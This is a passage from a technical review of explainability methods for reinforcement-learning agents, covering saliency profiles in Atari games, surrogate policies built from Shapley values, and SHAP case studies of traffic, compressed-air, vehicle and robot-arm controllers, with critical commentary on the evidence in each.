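Beylier and colleagues use the same 50 labelled states for every agent in a given environment. They took three states from each of 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents and kept 50 of these 60. A state qualifies only if all the chosen objects are present and none overlap. Because the states are fixed, any change in the profile must come from the network. However, a DQN agent's profile then describes its responses to states that A2C agents reached. The researchers repeated the measurement in Breakout with newly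 collected states and found the same overall development, although the shares for ball and bricks differed at some points in the training of DQN and QR-DQN.

### Bricks in Breakout

The first case study compares four algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents for each combination. The algorithms are A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards instead of its average. In Breakout, the bricks' and score display's shares of saliency fell under all four algorithms, and those of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. After that, the bricks regained a large share in DQN and QR-DQN but not in A2C and PPO.

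To see whether this affected play, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels.

| Algorithm | Share of bricks after training | Final score | Δr with recoloured bricks | Effect of recolouring score and wall |
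|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | about 20% | about 400 | about 0 | none measurable |
| PPO | about 20% | about 400 | about 0 | none measurable |
| DQN | about 60% | about 200 | close to −1 | none measurable |
| QR-DQN | about 60% | about 400 | close to −1 | none measurable |

QR-DQN is the most instructive case. It scored as well as A2C and PPO, so nobody could have predicted from its score that a change of colour would ruin its play.

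The recolouring test matters because the profiles are hard to compare across algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN output estimates of future reward, which in Breakout depends largely on the remaining bricks. The bricks could therefore have a high share without affecting which action gets the highest estimate. A2C and PPO also output action probabilities, which need not depend on how many points are left to win. The collapse in reward after recolouring rules out the possibility that the bricks affect only the estimates of DQN and QR-DQN and not their choice of action. The control shows that changing that many pixels does not always make them fail.

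It remains unclear what the agents use the bricks for. A Δr near −1 means the agents scored almost nothing, so they probably stopped returning the ball. An agent that tracked the ball and used the bricks only to choose a target should have lost much less.

A further experiment strengthens the evidence for a link between share and fragility. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past moments that they reuse. Beylier and colleagues varied its size from 100 to a million entries, with three agents per setting. Large buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The algorithm stayed the same, so differences between learning rules cannot explain the result. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and Beylier and colleagues suspect that something else contributes to its sensitivity.

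Across all four games, they tested whether profiles differ by algorithm with ANOSIM (analysis of similarities). This test ranks the distances between all pairs of profiles and compares pairs from the same group with pairs from different groups. Its statistic R is 1 if every pair from different groups is further apart than every pair from the same group, and about 0 if the grouping makes no difference. For the 40 agents in each game, the values were:

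| Game | R |
|---|---|
| Pong | 0.80 |
| Space Invaders | 0.88 |
| Breakout | 0.90 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.93 |

In every game p was 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 random reshufflings. Because R depends only on ranks, a tiny but consistent difference can produce a high R. The results show that the profiles differ recognisably with the algorithm and its settings, but only the recolouring experiment shows that such a difference affects play, and that experiment covers just Breakout.

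### Pong with a second ball

The second case study changes the reward. Beylier and colleagues wrote three versions of Pong and trained 50 A2C agents on each. The first has one ball and the usual scoring. The second adds another ball that carries no reward. In the third, the agent gains a point whenever it hits the added ball and loses a point whenever it misses.

At the end of training, the added ball had the larger share when it earned points, and the original ball did when the added ball was worthless. The profiles of these two groups hardly overlapped (R = 0.97, p = 0.01, 100 agents). The researchers attribute the difference to the reward, but the added ball also moves differently in the two versions. It bounces off the opponent's paddle when it is worthless and passes through the paddle when it earns points. The reward is still the likelier cause, but this comparison can't separate its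 effect from that of the ball's movement.

Then 20 agents from each version played 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. On average, agents went for the ball with the larger share more often. Another 20 agents per version, trained with the two colours swapped, showed the same pattern, so it does not depend on a ball's brightness.

We could have predicted from the reward, without saliency maps, that agents would go for the ball that earns more. The worthless ball is a better test. It kept a noticeable share of the saliency even though it earned nothing, and the agents sometimes went for it. Beylier and colleagues see this as an unintended strategy that the score would not reveal. They compare averages between versions of the game. Their evidence would be stronger if, among agents trained on the same version, those with a larger share for the worthless ball also chose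 it more often.

### A muscle-driven arm

For the third case study, the researchers trained PPO agents to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agents received images and *proprioception*, which is information about the arm's position, movement and forces. In one task, the arm used a joystick to park a toy car. Proprioception's share of the saliency rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and vision's share rose later, when the reward depended on parking.

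In the other task, a display shows a colour and the arm has to press whichever of four buttons matches it. Proprioception had a larger share than vision. Since the buttons never moved, Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents relied on something like muscle memory. They trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, the buttons had a significantly larger share in these agents than in ten trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009; Cohen's d = −1.31, a difference of 1.31 standard deviations between the group averages).

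The researchers call this a paired t-test, although the two groups consist of separate agents. The figures fit a test for independent groups, because an effect size of 1.31 with ten agents per group gives t ≈ 2.93 and p ≈ 0.009. The mislabelling therefore does not affect the result. When the researchers repeated the measurement with gradients, the difference was in the same direction but the test was inconclusive.

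A more serious difficulty is that the agents with moving buttons barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for the others. The larger share for the buttons may therefore come from incomplete learning or from the need to look for them. There was also no behavioural test of the muscle-memory explanation, like the one with recoloured bricks. Such a test could have moved the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and recorded whether the hand still went to the old positions. Even if the explanation is correct, relying on fixed positions is a fault only where buttons can move.

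### Objects that people define

A profile can contain only labelled objects. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of objects can bias the result and that relations such as distances and speeds are hard to label. In the Pong agents of Delfosse and colleagues, the decisive feature was the vertical distance between the two paddles. An h-profile would have split the saliency of this distance between the paddles, and a reader might well have concluded that the agent was simply attending to both.

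An object's size also affects its share of relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues divide relevance by an object's area, but the h-profile adds up all its pixels. If bricks covering 600 pixels have a share of 60% and a ball covering 4 pixels has 10%, each ball pixel has on average 25 times the relevance of a brick pixel, so the shares don't show that bricks matter six times as much as the ball. The finding that bricks have 60% in one algorithm and 20% in another is still meaningful, because the states and bricks are the same. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in their own Pong game, its share was already much larger before training began.

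The main comparisons also held with the other three saliency methods (gradients, smoothed gradients and blurring). The bricks again had a large share of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN, and the preferred ball in each version of Pong stayed the same. The sizes of the shares varied, though. In the researchers' Pong game, all three methods placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background, which the main profiles leave out. They also placed more on the agent's score display than LRP did, possibly because their maps are blurry and saliency from a paddle near the top of the screen spills onto it. A ranking of agents by their share for one object is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

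### Different states behind the same profile

Suppose one agent's relevance lies entirely on the ball in half of the states and entirely on the bricks in the other half, while a second agent's relevance is split equally between them in every state. Averaged over states, both have a profile of 50% ball and 50% bricks, although only the first switches between two modes. A similar shift occurred in the Breakout games that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, where relevance lay almost exclusively on the ball early in the game and spread to the area above the wall once the tunnel was open. Clustering the maps before averaging, as SpRAy does, would separate the two modes.

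Clustering cannot help with situations that are missing from the sample. A sample of fifty states will miss many rare situations by chance, and the labelling rules exclude others. In Space Invaders, every sampled state must contain a shield, so the profile cannot describe how the agent plays once the shields are gone.

The rules exclude every Breakout state without a ball, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found a serious failure in such a state. Late in the game, their agent sometimes missed the ball while its paddle was partly hidden at the right edge. It then kept choosing to move right because that action left the screen unchanged. It did not launch the next ball, and the game continued only if a random action interrupted the loop.

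## Tests of whether the explanation predicts the policy's actions

An h-profile lists how much relevance the ball and the bricks receive, but nobody could use it to predict which way the paddle will move next. It is fair to hold any explanation that claims to describe a policy to a more demanding standard, which is that someone who has the explanation and the state, but not the network, should be able to predict the action.

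### Fidelity and return

Researchers usually run this test with a program in place of a person. They fit a *surrogate policy*, a simpler model such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. Its *fidelity* is how often it chooses the same action as the network:

F = (1/|S|) Σ over s in S of 1{π̂(s) = π(s)}

Here π is the network's policy, π̂ is the surrogate, S is a set of recorded states, and 1{…} equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise.

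High fidelity can be misleading. If a car goes straight in 90% of its states, the explanation "it always goes straight" has a fidelity of 90% but misses every turn. A tree with a fidelity of 92% makes only a fifth fewer errors than that explanation. S should also exclude the states used to fit the surrogate, because a large tree can memorise them.

Researchers also put the surrogate in control and measure the return it earns. One wrong action can lead to a state that the network never visits, where the surrogate has no examples to go by and is more likely to be wrong again. Even if a surrogate is right in 99% of the network's states and its mistakes are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a mistake in only 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). How much a mistake matters depends on the task, since Pac-Man can turn back after a wrong turn but a spacecraft about to land may crash. VIPER (Bastani,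 Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which uses a decision tree as the surrogate, reduces the problem by running the tree, recording the network's action for each state the tree reaches, and adding these examples to the tree's training data.

A surrogate can also earn the same return as the network while behaving differently. In the road-sign city, a surrogate that turned left at the first junction would lose no return, because that route to the goal is equally long.

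### Rebuilding the action from its attributions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the prediction test to attributions. They objected that people who look at a saliency map work out the agent's next move from their own knowledge of the game, so two viewers may predict different moves from the same map. Their method uses a fixed rule instead:

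1. For every feature, such as a pellet in Pac-Man, compute an attribution for each possible action.
2. Label the feature with the action for which its attribution is largest. A pellet to the west of the player would ideally get the label "west".
3. Count the labels of all features within a distance λ of the player. The most common label is the predicted action.

A second version counts every feature but weights a feature at distance r by exp(−r²). Researchers have to choose a distance measure that suits the game. Chen and colleagues used steps along the grid in Pac-Man, straight-line distance in Space Invaders, and one plus the number of intervening bricks in Breakout. They limited the count to nearby features because distant pellets often received high attributions, although altering them rarely changed the agent's move.

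The table shows how often the first version predicted the network's action, using the best λ for each entry:

| Game | Hiding one feature or object | Chess score of Puri and colleagues | Best of three gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, input as a grid of locations | 66% | 52% | 30% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, input as images | 40% | 34% | 38% |
| Space Invaders | 34% | 35% | 38% |
| Breakout | 46% | 34% | 44% |

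The grid version has four moves, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The gradient methods hardly beat that. Chen and colleagues report no score for always guessing the agent's most common action, which would be a harder baseline to beat. In both Pac-Man games, the predictions in the table use only the pellets, so a ghost next to the player has no effect on them.

Attributions can score this low and still contain the information needed to predict the action. Integrated Gradients, one of the three gradient methods, is complete, which means that its attributions for an action add up to the network's output for that action minus its output for an all-zero baseline. Adding the baseline output back for each action therefore shows which action the network chooses, apart from numerical error. Yet the method scored only 30% on the grid version, because the rule ignores most features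 and discards the sizes of the attributions.

Researchers have to run the network on a state to get its attributions, so they already know the action when they test whether the attributions predict it. A high score would show that a saliency map is a good record of one decision. It wouldn't show that a reader who had studied a thousand maps could predict the agent's action in the next state, which a global explanation should allow.

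Chen and colleagues also compared Pac-Man agents from different stages of training, which won 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of 100 test games. The agent that never won already agreed with the ghost labels about as often as the better agents did. The researchers conclude that agents learn to survive before they learn to win. This is plausible, but counting how often each agent runs into a ghost would be a more direct check.

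### SILVER's rule from boundary points

SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses Shapley values to produce a rule that also applies to new states. It has five steps:

1. Compute the Shapley values of all features in each recorded state. Together they form a vector.
2. Cluster the vectors into as many groups as there are actions.
3. Find *boundary points*, which are equally far from the centres of two groups.
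4. Translate each boundary point back into a state.
5. Fit a linear equation to these states. The surrogate takes one action on one side of the boundary and the other action on the other side.

In the toy problem CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. For an agent trained with DQN, SILVER gives

f = −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018

where x is the cart's position, ẋ its speed, θ the pole's angle and θ̇ the speed at which the angle changes. The sign of f determines the direction of the push, so a person can predict the surrogate's action in any state with a pocket calculator.

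SILVER's project page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*, reports that the surrogate's performance varied 23% less than the network's across the environments tested. This is an advantage if the surrogate will replace the network, but it is evidence against fidelity, because a surrogate with steadier results must behave differently from the network somewhere.

The fourth step is the weakest, because different states can have the same attributions. Braking controller A brakes with probability 0.5 at positions 0.1 and 0.4, so its attribution is +0.35 at both, and nobody could tell the two positions apart from that number. A point midway between two cluster centres may not correspond to any state.

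SILVER was designed for tasks with two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends it to Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine. A boundary point may then lie close to several clusters, so the distances no longer show which action belongs to it. The researchers therefore run the network on each reconstructed state and record its action. Nine clusters form 36 pairs, so they fit their trees and regressions to just 36 points, an average of four per action.

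### Fitting surrogates to every recorded state

*ReShap*, a successor to this work, drops the boundary points. It runs each trained policy for 1,000 episodes, records every state and action, and fits a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to all of this data. The logistic regression computes a score for each action, while the linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it. In the Atari games, the inputs are 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen.

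*ReShap* computes Shapley values for the recorded states but does not use them to select the states or train the surrogates. Its results therefore show how well trees and regressions can imitate these policies, but they do not test whether Shapley values predict actions.

Even on CartPole, the Shapley values may be unnecessary. *ReShap* also gives a linear rule for a DQN agent, and rescaling its boundary to SILVER's form yields −0.56x − 0.48ẋ − 1.52θ − θ̇ − 0.04, which is fairly similar to SILVER's boundary. The two rules for PPO differ more, since the angle's weight relative to θ̇ is 6.5 in one and 1 in the other, though the rules may describe separately trained agents.

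The next table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original policy's return. In LunarLander, the agent has to land a spacecraft softly.

| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
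| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The percentages are extreme partly because the original agents score low. If an agent scores only 20 points, a surrogate that crashes and scores −294 gets about −1,470% of the agent's return.

In LunarLander with DQN, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of states, and the logistic regression did so in 73.0%. Yet the tree earned less than half the network's return, while the logistic regression earned almost twice the network's return. A perfect copy would earn about the same return as the network, so the logistic regression performs better than the network but describes it poorly. *ReShap* treats return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That ranking makes sense for someone who wants a readable controller to replace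 the network, but fidelity matters more to someone who wants to understand the network.

Linear regression fails because, like the Shapley formula in *ReShap*, it averages action numbers that have no meaningful order. In LunarLander, if the policy sometimes fires the left engine (action 1) and sometimes the right (action 3) in similar states, the regression fires the main engine (action 2). Its coefficients are also misleading. In the equation for the DQN agent, vertical speed has a coefficient of only −0.03, which makes it look irrelevant, but it has the largest mean absolute Shapley value. In the logistic regression, its coefficient for the main engine is −5.08, so a faster fall makes firing that engine more likely. The linear equation doesn't show this because the main engine's number lies between those of the other actions.

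*ReShap* prints its decision trees with only three levels so that people can read them, but measures the fidelity and return of the full trees, so its results don't establish how well the readable versions perform. For the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, one end point of the short tree covers 76,141 recorded states, and the network took action 7 in 99.7% of them, so the short tree describes at least this part of the recorded play very well. The path to that end point requires feature 13 to be above 0.81, feature 7 to be at most 1.97 and feature 11 to be at most 20.08. These features come from a neural network and have no known meaning, so a reader can predict the action without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. In LunarLander, the features are physical quantities, and the PPO agent's tree predicts that the main engine will fire when the vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and the angular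 velocity is at most 0.02.

The table omits A2C in the two Atari games because each of those agents always took the same action. Their Shapley values are close to zero, and every surrogate that *ReShap* could fit matches them perfectly, so the comparison is uninformative. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states.

### Asking people to predict the surrogate

*ReShap* also includes a study with 50 participants. They received a decision tree for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man and feature values for four states, and had to work out the action for each state. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

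An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, whether or not the network would have done the same. The study therefore tested whether people can follow a tree. The participants probably saw the earlier tree by Qian and colleagues, which came from the 36 boundary points, rather than the one that *ReShap* presents. In one question, feature 12 is about 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. These values don't seem to fit the tree in *ReShap*, whose thresholds along the path described above are all about 20 or less. They fit the earlier tree, which checks the same three features against thresholds of 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695. All three values are lower, so the answer is action 7.

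*ReShap* charts the answers, times and ratings without stating an average, and concludes that its surrogates preserve human comprehension and trust. The study can't show that the tree improved comprehension or trust, because no group worked without it or with a different explanation. Participants also didn't have to predict the network's own action, which is what would matter to a person relying on the original controller.

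### How reliable the Shapley values are

These surrogates don't test the Shapley values themselves, so other experiments are needed. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) uses six simulated tasks, one with a lunar lander and five with robots that have to move forward quickly. The controllers take 8 to 27 features as input and output 2 to 8 continuous numbers, such as the torques at a robot's joints.

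Engelhardt and colleagues tested KernelSHAP, a common method for approximating Shapley values that fills in unknown features from a background sample. To find out how large this sample must be, they explained 1,000 states with backgrounds of 1 to 100 states and compared the results with those from a background of 1,000 states. With random samples, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of background states. For the lunar lander, their fitted curve gives an error of about 0.16 standard deviations of the action at N = 10 and 0.05 at N = 100. Using the centres of N clusters as the background reduced these errors to about 0.08 and 0.01. They consider five background states enough, because the error is then well below the typical spread of the Shapley values.

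This shows that the values stabilise quickly as the sample grows, but the stable values could still mislead a reader. For each task, all the backgrounds came from the same ten runs, so the experiment doesn't show how the values would change with a background from a different source. KernelSHAP also fills in missing features from their marginal distribution, so even a large sample doesn't rule out impossible combinations of features.

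Engelhardt and colleagues then tested whether a feature's mean absolute Shapley value predicts how much the agent's return depends on that feature. The two correlated significantly in most tasks. The exceptions tended to be fragile tasks, where a small change in the action can cause a catastrophic failure. A feature that changes a joint's torque only slightly gets a low Shapley value, even if that change keeps the robot from falling over. This resembles the gap between fidelity and return, where a small difference in actions can also produce a large difference in outcome.

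### Grouping behaviour before explaining it

A single tree or equation has to cover everything the policy does. Some researchers first divide the behaviour into parts and then explain each part. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, do this with recorded runs:

1. A neural network reads sequences of up to 60 states and actions and learns to predict the states that follow. As it reads, it assigns each step one of 16 or 128 codes.
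2. A clustering program groups the codes, based on how often one follows another and how similar they are.
3. People look at examples from each group and name the behaviour.
4. For each group, the researchers train an *imitation model*, which learns to predict the actions in that group's segments.
5. To explain a new action, they find the imitation model whose prediction is closest to it and report that model's group.

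In Seaquest, a submarine game, this produced ten groups, including "moving left", "filling oxygen" and "agent killed". Three of the ten shared the same vague label, which covered varied exploration. The recordings came from partly trained agents, which explore a lot.

The description of the second step seems to contain a mistake. The formula for how strongly two codes belong together adds the squared distance between them, so it would group dissimilar codes more easily, which is the opposite of the stated aim. Rishav and colleagues also adjusted the weight of this distance until the groups made sense to people, so having many easily named groups is weak evidence that the policy itself is organised this way.

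The paper reports high accuracy for the last step but gives no figure. Such a figure would be hard to define because nobody knows which group an action really belongs to. The method also needs the action before it can choose a group, so it can't predict what the policy will do. When the submarine moves left and the explanation is "moving left", the reader learns very little. A prediction test would have to choose the group from the state and the preceding steps alone, then check whether that group's imitation model predicts the action in new runs.

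*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states by how the policy moves between them rather than by which action it takes in them. From each group it picks a few *strategic states*, which serve as intermediate goals. For an agent that crosses a building, the states in one room might form a group, with the doorway as its strategic state. The explanation "from this room it heads for the door" predicts where the agent will go but leaves the individual steps open. A better measure than fidelity would therefore be the share of new runs in which the agent passes through the doorway, compared with the share for an agent that wanders at random.

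## Case reports from traffic, power, vehicle and robot controllers

People can check a claim like "from this room it heads for the door" because rooms and doors have names. Controllers for machines usually have named inputs too, such as pressures, speeds and joint angles, and a specialist knows roughly how each one should affect the output. Engelhardt and colleagues list early SHAP studies of traffic lights, car control and power systems, where Zhang and colleagues studied emergency control. Engineers in such studies often judge the attributions by whether they agree with physics or common practice. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the Pong agents' saliency maps also looked sensible until researchers froze the opponent's paddle.

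### Three levels of SHAP in a compressed-air plant

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for the compressed air supply of a tool factory. The plant has about 5 cubic metres of storage and three 30 kW compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off. The controller receives the air pressure, a forecast of demand one, three or five 5-second steps ahead, and the current level of each compressor, and outputs a setpoint for each compressor. On one representative day of factory data, the simulated controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one because it kept the pressure lower.

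The researchers computed SHAP values for 120 randomly sampled states, with 1,024 other random states as the background, and examined them at three levels:

| Level | What they plotted | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| All states | Mean absolute SHAP value of each input | Pressure comes first, usually followed by the first forecast value |
| One input | SHAP value against the input's value | Low pressure and high forecast demand raise the output, both almost linearly |
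| One decision | Contributions for nine combinations of pressure and demand | Pressure contributes most strongly at its extremes, and the compressor levels contribute little |

The explanation of a single decision can differ from the summary, which ranks pressure first. The SHAP values for pressure lie almost on a straight line that runs from positive to negative. Where this line crosses zero, the SHAP value is too small to show that pressure matters, and someone who saw only a decision near that point might conclude that the controller ignores pressure. The summary is a better guide to how strongly the controller responds to pressure, because a nearly linear response is about as steep at the crossing as anywhere else.

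But the summary depends on which states go into it. For a linear response, an input's SHAP value is its slope times its distance from the average, so inputs that vary more get larger values. Suppose the normalised pressure is spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.3 in the random states, but evenly within 0.05 of the target in the running plant. The average distance would drop from 0.15 to 0.025. Pressure would have a sixth of its charted importance, and the forecast might well rank first. The chart shows how the network responds across random states, which may differ from what drives its decisions during a working day.

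The low scores of the compressor levels are also hard to interpret, because Bezold and colleagues explain the sum of the three setpoints. If a high level on one compressor raises its own setpoint by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the effects cancel and the level scores zero, even though it determines which machine runs. Bezold and colleagues suggest that the controller gives priority to pressure and demand, or that the choice of compressor matters little in this plant. Separate attributions for each setpoint would show whether cancellation is the reason.

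They also conclude from the forecast's high score that the controller anticipates demand. However, the controller's inputs don't include current demand, and the first forecast value covers only the next 5 seconds, so a controller that merely reacted to demand would need that value just as much. The later forecast values would be better evidence of anticipation, but they contributed little.

Bezold and colleagues checked the attributions in two ways. Average gradients over 800 random states gave mostly the same ranking as SHAP, but not in the version with three compressors and three forecast values. In that version, SHAP ranked the first compressor's level above the first forecast value, and the gradients reversed that order.

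The other check queries the network directly. The researchers held the pressure fixed, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, and recorded the setpoints. The output rose with demand, smoothly for one compressor and in steps for three, much as an engineer would switch on extra machines. This is better evidence about the controller than the SHAP charts because it shows the actual outputs. But it covers only part of normal operation, since three of the five pressures they tried were above the plant's 8 bar limit.

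Bezold and colleagues set aside the most revealing result. After five rounds of training, the attributions for the same three-compressor version ranked the first compressor's level as the most important input, ahead of pressure and demand. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only for a competent controller. It seems at least as likely that the attributions correctly described a bad controller. Engineers can't use an attribution chart to find faults if they trust it only when it agrees with physics. The first compressor's level still outranked the forecast after full training, so this surprising dependence was worth testing.

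With one forecast value and three compressors, there are five inputs including pressure, and a random ranking would put pressure and the forecast in the top two places one time in ten. A plausible ranking is therefore some evidence against pure noise, but not against errors that favour the expected inputs, such as sampling the pressure over too wide a range.

### Following a car along one drive

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) took their states from test drives on new, randomly generated routes. They did not use random states because these could contain combinations of values that never occurred in training. The controller receives seven inputs: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. It outputs a number from −1, for the hardest braking, to 1, for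 the strongest acceleration. Its reward penalises slow driving, energy use, jerky movements and speeding.

Liessner and colleagues plot each input along the route instead of reporting averages, and colour the curve by the input's SHAP value at each point. This shows the direction of each effect and the order of events. A plain average of the SHAP values would be useless because the background comes from the same drive, so the values would cancel.

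They also show a single decision, 270 metres into the drive. The car is travelling at 21.7 metres per second where the limit is 33.3, yet its speed has an attribution of −0.78, towards braking. This may be because the car drove more slowly over much of the route, so its higher speed here gives it less reason to accelerate than usual.

That decision can't show how the car prepares for a lower speed limit, because the controller receives limits only up to 150 metres ahead and the limit doesn't change within that distance. A plot of the whole route can include places where the car approaches a lower limit. To test what the plot suggests, a researcher could move a speed-limit sign in the simulator and check whether the car starts to brake at a different place.

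Saulières counts SHAP as a global method when researchers compute it for every state of an episode, but a pattern found on one route may not hold on others. Engelhardt and colleagues find the coloured curves very clear for this simple problem but harder to use for controllers with several outputs. They also warn against misinterpreting sudden jumps in SHAP values over time.

### Traffic signals

*Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control* (Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla, 2019) studied traffic signals at a roundabout. The controller uses readings from detectors in the road to choose the phase, meaning which streams of traffic get a green light. According to *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of learned signal control, the detectors furthest ahead of the junction had higher SHAP values because they are better indicators of congestion.

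Liessner and colleagues give a more mixed account of the same work, noting that overfitting and unintuitive explanations remained a problem. The unintuitive explanations deserve as much attention as the finding about detectors. Each could be an error in the attributions or a real but unexpected dependence, and only changing the inputs would show which. Researchers probably publish few studies in which the attributions made no sense, so the number of plausible case reports is weak evidence of how often the method works.

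A controller's good performance can also make its explanation seem more credible than it is. Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, combined SHAP with deep Q-learning and report that travel time improved by about 21%. This improvement is evidence for the controller, not for its explanation. SHAP values computed on a Q-learning network's outputs would explain its estimates of future reward, not directly its choice of signal phase.

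Researchers still commonly appeal to engineering knowledge. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a signal controller with an attention mechanism, a part of the network that computes how much weight to give each input. They present the close match between these weights and traffic engineering principles as a reason to trust the system.

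### A queue beyond the sensors

Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, constructed a case where a reasonable attribution leaves out what an operator needs to know. Their controller runs the signals at a simulated four-way junction. Its 21 inputs describe the current phase, whether the minimum green time has passed, and the density and queue in each of eight lanes. Every 5 seconds, it chooses one of four phases.

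Ten minutes into the simulation, a stationary vehicle blocks the northbound lane for ten minutes. It is upstream of the sensors, so they can't detect the queue behind it and the lane still appears lightly used. In a SHAP plot from ten seconds after the blockage begins, the decision looks ordinary.

The SHAP plot still describes how the network used its readings, but those readings look ordinary and do not show the queue. Averaging the SHAP values over every decision during the blockage would not reveal the queue either, because none of those states contain information about it. To discover the problem, someone has to look at the junction itself or at what happens after the controller acts.

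Gozlan and Goldman do this by simulating possible futures. At each decision, their program draws 100 actions from the policy, simulates the result of each distinct action, and repeats this from the resulting states to a depth of three decisions. It then compares the most likely future with the one that follows the second most likely action. For the decision in the SHAP plot, it advises the operator to intervene and choose another phase. About four minutes later, with the lane still blocked, it advises the operator to trust the controller.

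The example shows why attributions to the controller's inputs can't reveal a hidden queue, but it is much weaker evidence that the simulated futures can. They extend only 15 seconds ahead, and the first warning comes so soon after the blockage that little of a queue could have formed. The program might have given the same advice on an open road, and Gozlan and Goldman don't report that comparison or whether following the advice reduced waiting times. Their simulator also contains the stationary vehicle, whereas an operator at a real junction would have to learn of the obstruction before adding it to the simulation.

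### Causal and marginal values for a robot arm

A robot arm raises a different problem, because some of its controller's inputs physically determine others. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) trained an arm to move a lever from one angle to another. The controller has eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the three joints and open or close the gripper.

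They compare KernelSHAP, which uses marginal values, with *causal SHAP*, introduced by Heskes and colleagues in 2020. Causal SHAP fills in the unknown features as they would be if someone physically set the known ones:

v(C) = E[ f(X) | do(X_C = x_C) ]

Here f is the network's output, and "do" means setting the features in C to their values in the state being explained. Turning a joint moves the gripper, which changes its distance to the lever. Moving the lever also changes that distance but does not turn the joint.

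In a simplified example, one joint has two equally common positions, each with its own distance to the lever, and the controller pushes at one and pulls at the other. For the probability of pushing when it pushes, the credit depends on the method and on which input the network uses:

| Input the network uses | Marginal: joint, distance | Conditional: joint, distance | Causal: joint, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
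| Distance only | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| Joint angle only | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ | ½, 0 |

The causal method assigns importance to the joint angle even when the network uses only the distance, because turning the joint would change the distance. When the network uses only the joint angle, the method assigns no importance to the distance, because changing the distance alone would not turn the joint.

Remman and colleagues recorded 15 runs on the real robot and explained three moments from two of them, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. They used the other 13 runs as the background data. For causal SHAP, they also had to specify a causal order, with the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and distances, and finally the lever's angle.

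KernelSHAP generally gave more weight to the distances, while causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. During the pull, the two distances accounted for over half of the total KernelSHAP values for three of the four outputs. Remman and colleagues argue that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition, because a controller that moves joints should need information about their positions.

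This agreement is partly a result of the setup, because Remman and colleagues supplied the order of causes themselves, and they attribute the joints' higher scores to the joints' early place in that order. In the simplified example, the joint likewise gets at least ¼ whichever input the network uses. The causal values are also not always the more intuitive ones. When the arm grasped the lever, KernelSHAP ranked the lever's angle highest, while causal SHAP gave it the lowest score overall. Remman and colleagues find this low score curious because the arm needs to know where the lever is.

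The order also contains relationships known to be wrong. It makes the joint angles a cause of the gripper's opening, and it includes the target angle because the software required a place for it, although the target angle affects none of the other inputs. The target angle's scores were similar under both methods, which suggests that its false position did little harm.

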